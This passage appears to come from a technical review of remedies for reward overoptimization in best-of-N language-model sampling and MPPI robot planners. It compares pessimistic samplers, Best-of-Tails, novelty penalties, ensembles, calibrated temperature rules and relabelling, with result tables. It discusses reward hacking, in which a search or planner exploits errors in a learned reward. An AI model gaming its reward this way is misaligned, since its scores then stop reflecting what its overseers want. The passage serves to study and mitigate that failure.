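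The penalty removes most of the decline on GSM8K, although accuracy still slips from a peak of 82.6%. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model altogether works best, so the penalty must do more than correct the reward's errors. The predictor learned from typical answers to GSM8K problems, so it probably favours ordinary, properly formatted answers, and much of the earlier loss seemed to come from bad formatting. In the paper's example, the penalty moves a long wrong answer without the required ending from first place out of 1,000 to 996th. A majority vote also favours typical answers, so it would be a natural comparison.

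The method depends on which features the predictor learns to reproduce. When it was trained on random features instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples never exceeded 75%. Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately but were slightly worse at selecting answers, because they also reproduced the features of unusual answers. Any penalty of this kind will also lower the score of a correct answer reached in an unusual way.

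### Weights that rise more slowly with the score

Huang and colleagues leave the scores alone and change how strongly a high score counts. Their pessimistic sampler gives each answer the weight

$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \tau}{\beta}\right),$$

with the cut-off $\tau$ chosen so that the weights average one over the batch. The sampler then goes through the answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and outputs the first one it accepts. Answers below the cut-off never win. Above it, the weight grows in a straight line, whereas soft best-of-N uses an exponential.

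Limiting the chi-squared distance instead of the KL divergence gives straight-line weights, which also require fewer candidates. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the sampler needs on the order of ten candidates, up to a logarithmic factor. The same method with exponential weights can take $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Because $\beta$ sets the strength of the search, drawing more samples does not weaken the guarantee.

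The table shows the percentage change in accuracy with up to 8,192 samples, relative to a single answer from the language model Phi-3-Mini. The MMLU questions are multiple-choice and cover maths and chemistry.

| Benchmark and method | OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | Gemma-RM, 2 billion | Llama-RM, 3 billion | ArmoRM, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimistic | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
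| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| MMLU, pessimistic | −0.7 | +14.3 | +24.5 | +21.1 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.6 | +7.6 | +25.4 | +16.2 |
| MATH, pessimistic | +3.4 | +18.4 | +41.5 | +26.7 |
| MATH, best-of-N | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |

The only clear difference is on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, where the sampler prevents a loss but gains almost nothing. The margins of error on MMLU and MATH are four to six points. The comparison also favours the sampler, which used the best value of $\beta$ while best-of-N had to use all 8,192 samples. Huang and colleagues expected a small advantage here, since in their theory a well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

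Hsu and colleagues let the scores decide between exponential and straight-line weights. Best-of-Tails looks at the top $\sqrt N$ scores for a prompt and estimates how tightly they crowd towards the maximum, using a standard tool called the Hill estimator. From the estimate $\hat\kappa$ it computes

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}, \qquad w(y) = \left(1 + (\alpha-1)\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

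The weights become exponential as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and are linear at $\alpha = 2$. In their main tests, Hsu and colleagues set $\kappa_0$ to the median estimate across prompts, so the median prompt gets $\alpha = 1.5$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, an answer scoring 1 is about 148 times as likely to be chosen as an answer scoring 0.5 under exponential weights, 2.9 times as likely at $\alpha = 1.5$, and 1.8 times as likely at $\alpha = 2$. On a typical prompt, Best-of-Tails therefore behaves much more like the cautious rule than like soft best-of-N.

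In tests with up to 1,024 samples, it reached higher accuracy than the pessimistic sampler, and its accuracy did not fall at high sample counts as best-of-N's did. The formula Hsu and colleagues give for the pessimistic sampler has no cut-off $\tau$, so an answer scoring 1 can never be more than twice as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5, however small $\lambda$ is. If they ran the sampler without a cut-off, that would help explain why its accuracy levelled off so early.

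A more basic problem is that the upper tail of the overall score distribution does not show whether the top answers are good. In Yano and colleagues' theory, a heavy upper tail is harmless if it consists of correct answers' scores. Best-of-Tails gives the same weights to two reward models with identical score distributions, even if one ranks correct answers highest and the other ranks wrong answers highest. The tail estimate is also noisy below about 50 samples because it uses at most seven scores.

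### Setting a planner's temperature from its errors

For robot planners, Bakshi and Bose work out how far a search should go when an engineer knows only the spread of the reward's errors, $\sigma_e$. The guaranteed gain is the learned gain minus $\sigma_e s$, where $s=\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is the distance moved from the batch. Their main theorem identifies the weights that make this guarantee as large as possible. They are the straight-line weights of the pessimistic sampler, applied to plans,

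$$w_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat J_i - \tau}{\lambda}\right), \qquad \text{at the temperature where}\quad \lambda s = \sigma_e.$$

With these weights, $\lambda s$ is the extra learned return from moving one more unit of distance, and it shrinks as the planner searches harder. In the worst case, each unit also reduces true return by $\sigma_e$, so the planner should stop when $\lambda s = \sigma_e$. If $\sigma_e$ is at least as large as the spread of the learned returns, the loss exceeds the gain from the first step onward, and the best choice is not to search.

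In the example of plans A, B and C, the errors are 0, 0 and 3, with a spread of 1.41. The rule gives A no weight, B a weight of 0.41 and the overrated C a weight of 0.59, for an average true return of 2.83. Equal weights give 2.33, and MPPI's exponential weights give 2.62 at their best temperature.

Bakshi and Bose checked the rule at 2,042 states from their simulated tasks, using the true error spread. The rule never lost at any of them, and its average gain ranged from 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations across settings. Standard MPPI under hard search had a larger average gain in ten of the thirteen settings, but its loss at the worst state in each setting ranged from 1.6 to 8.0 standard deviations. A robot plans hundreds of times per episode, so it has many chances to reach such a state.

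A real robot's engineer does not know $\sigma_e$. Their practical version, the calibrated rule, estimates it from a small number of comparisons:

1. Take 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and have a trusted judge rank each pair.
2. Find the share of pairs that the learned reward puts in the same order, and convert it to an estimated on-proposal correlation $\hat\rho$ with the sine formula given earlier.
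3. If $\hat\rho$ is zero or negative, give every plan equal weight, which turns the search off.
4. Otherwise, at each planning step, set $\sigma_e$ to $\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$ times the spread of the learned returns, and find the temperature at which $\lambda s$ equals it.

The resulting search selects only weakly among plans. If the learned returns are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.37 lets the planner move about as far as it would by averaging the best 180 of 256 plans. Even a correlation of 0.9 lets it move only as far as it would by averaging the best 52.

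### How the planner fixes compare

The next table gives average true returns. Every method with a learned reward uses hard search, except those in the last two rows, which set their own temperature. The calibrated rule used the simulator's true return as its judge.

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
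| Copied policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Equal weights | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Standard MPPI | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| χ² weights | 364 | 303 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
| χ² weights, mean of five rewards | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| Mean of five rewards minus one standard deviation | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| χ² weights, automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
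| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

Changing the shape of the weights does little by itself. Exponential and χ² weights gave similar true returns when they moved the same distance, so χ² weights help mainly because they move less.

The calibrated rule scored 840 on the drawer with synthetic labels, compared with 504 for standard MPPI. Some of this gain comes from averaging five reward networks, since hard search with the same five scored 611 on the drawer and 351 on the plate. The rule was also the only fix that worked on the drawer with human labels. Bakshi and Bose repeated the calibration with five separate sets of 100 pairs, and the robot succeeded in all 50 runs in each of the three arm settings.

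But equal weights did at least as well as the calibrated rule in all three of those settings, and the copied policy did better than both. The rule protected the robot by searching very little, and with human labels, all five calibrations turned the search off. Searching so little hurts performance where search can help. On HalfCheetah, the rule scored 357, well below the 521 from an automatic temperature, and it also lost some of the gain on the window task. The hopper was the only task where it clearly beat equal weights and slightly beat the copied policy.

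The results also depend on who ranks the 100 pairs. When the researcher who had labelled the drawer clips also ranked the proposals, the calibrated rule searched too hard, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, with a return of 574. With the other researcher's rankings, the rule barely searched, and the drawer opened in all 10 runs, with a return of 845. The learned reward had presumably picked up the first researcher's mistakes, which inflated the estimated correlation, and the many ties inflated it further. Correcting for the share of ties raised the return with the first researcher's rankings to 822, and the drawer opened in all 10 runs. The correction reduces the amount of search but cannot reveal a bias that the learned reward shares with the person ranking the pairs.

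### Combining several reward models

The fixes so far leave the learned reward unchanged. Ensembles are meant to improve it by training several reward models and averaging their scores, often minus a penalty for disagreement. Earlier studies of language models reached different conclusions about how much this helps. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that conservative ensembles nearly eliminated the decline in best-of-N. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the models can share the same errors.

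In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, subtracting one standard deviation of the disagreement among five networks raised the drawer's return from 504 to 801 with synthetic labels, and the drawer opened in all 10 runs. With human labels, it opened in 1 of 10. Their explanation is that the networks disagree about unfamiliar states, so the penalty keeps the planner away from states that some of them overrate. The penalty doesn't catch errors that all five networks share, because the networks don't disagree there.

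Networks trained on the same labels are likely to share errors. The largest gap between disagreement and true error implied that 87% of the error variance is common to all networks. If so, averaging five of them removes only about 10% of the variance. Training and running five networks also takes five times as much compute as one, which is trivial for Bakshi and Bose's small networks but substantial for a large reward model.

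### Labelling what the planner does

New labels can correct errors that every network shares, provided they cover the states the planner visits. Bakshi and Bose used 500 synthetic labels for the drawer task. They trained a reward on 250 labeled pairs from the original data, ran the planner against it, and used the other 250 labels on clips of what the planner did. Hard search then scored 834, compared with 504 when all 500 labels came from the original data.

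Adding the penalty for disagreement raised the return to 975, about as high as with 2,000 ordinary labels, and the drawer opened in all 10 runs. No other result with 500 labels had hard search beating the copied policy's return of 898 on this task, so this is the best evidence that a remedy can make search useful rather than just harmless.

Relabelling requires running a planner that exploits its reward and recording the failures. This is harmless in a simulator but could damage a physical robot. One round also corrects only the errors that the first planner found, and a planner with the new reward may find others.

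### Labels, settings and fair comparisons

Several of these methods run without true rewards, but choosing their settings usually requires true rewards or a stand-in such as a gold reward model.

| Remedy | True rewards or new labels needed | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned N, soft best-of-N | A scored sample, once | Gold-reward tests with small language models; one simulated robot study for soft best-of-N |
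| Early stopping | None while running | One pool of maths, proof and programming answers |
| Regularised best-of-N | A validation set for the penalty's strength | One language model, 128 answers per prompt |
| Pessimistic sampler | Enough to choose β | Mainly three benchmarks with checkable answers |
| Best-of-Tails | Enough to choose λ and κ₀ | The same three benchmarks and AlpacaFarm |
| Novelty penalty | Enough to choose its strength | One language model, mainly one reward model |
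| Calibrated rule | 100 ranked pairs of proposals | Simulated robots in one study |
| Ensembles | None beyond the training labels | Language models and simulated robots |
| Labelling the planner's clips | New comparisons after each round | The drawer task, for the comparison at equal label counts |

Anyone with enough true rewards to tune a penalty could use them to tune $N$ instead, so these methods should be compared with best-of-N at its best sample count, not its largest. On GSM8K, this comparison reduces the novelty penalty's advantage from about ten points at 512 samples to about three (a peak of 82.6% versus 79.3%).
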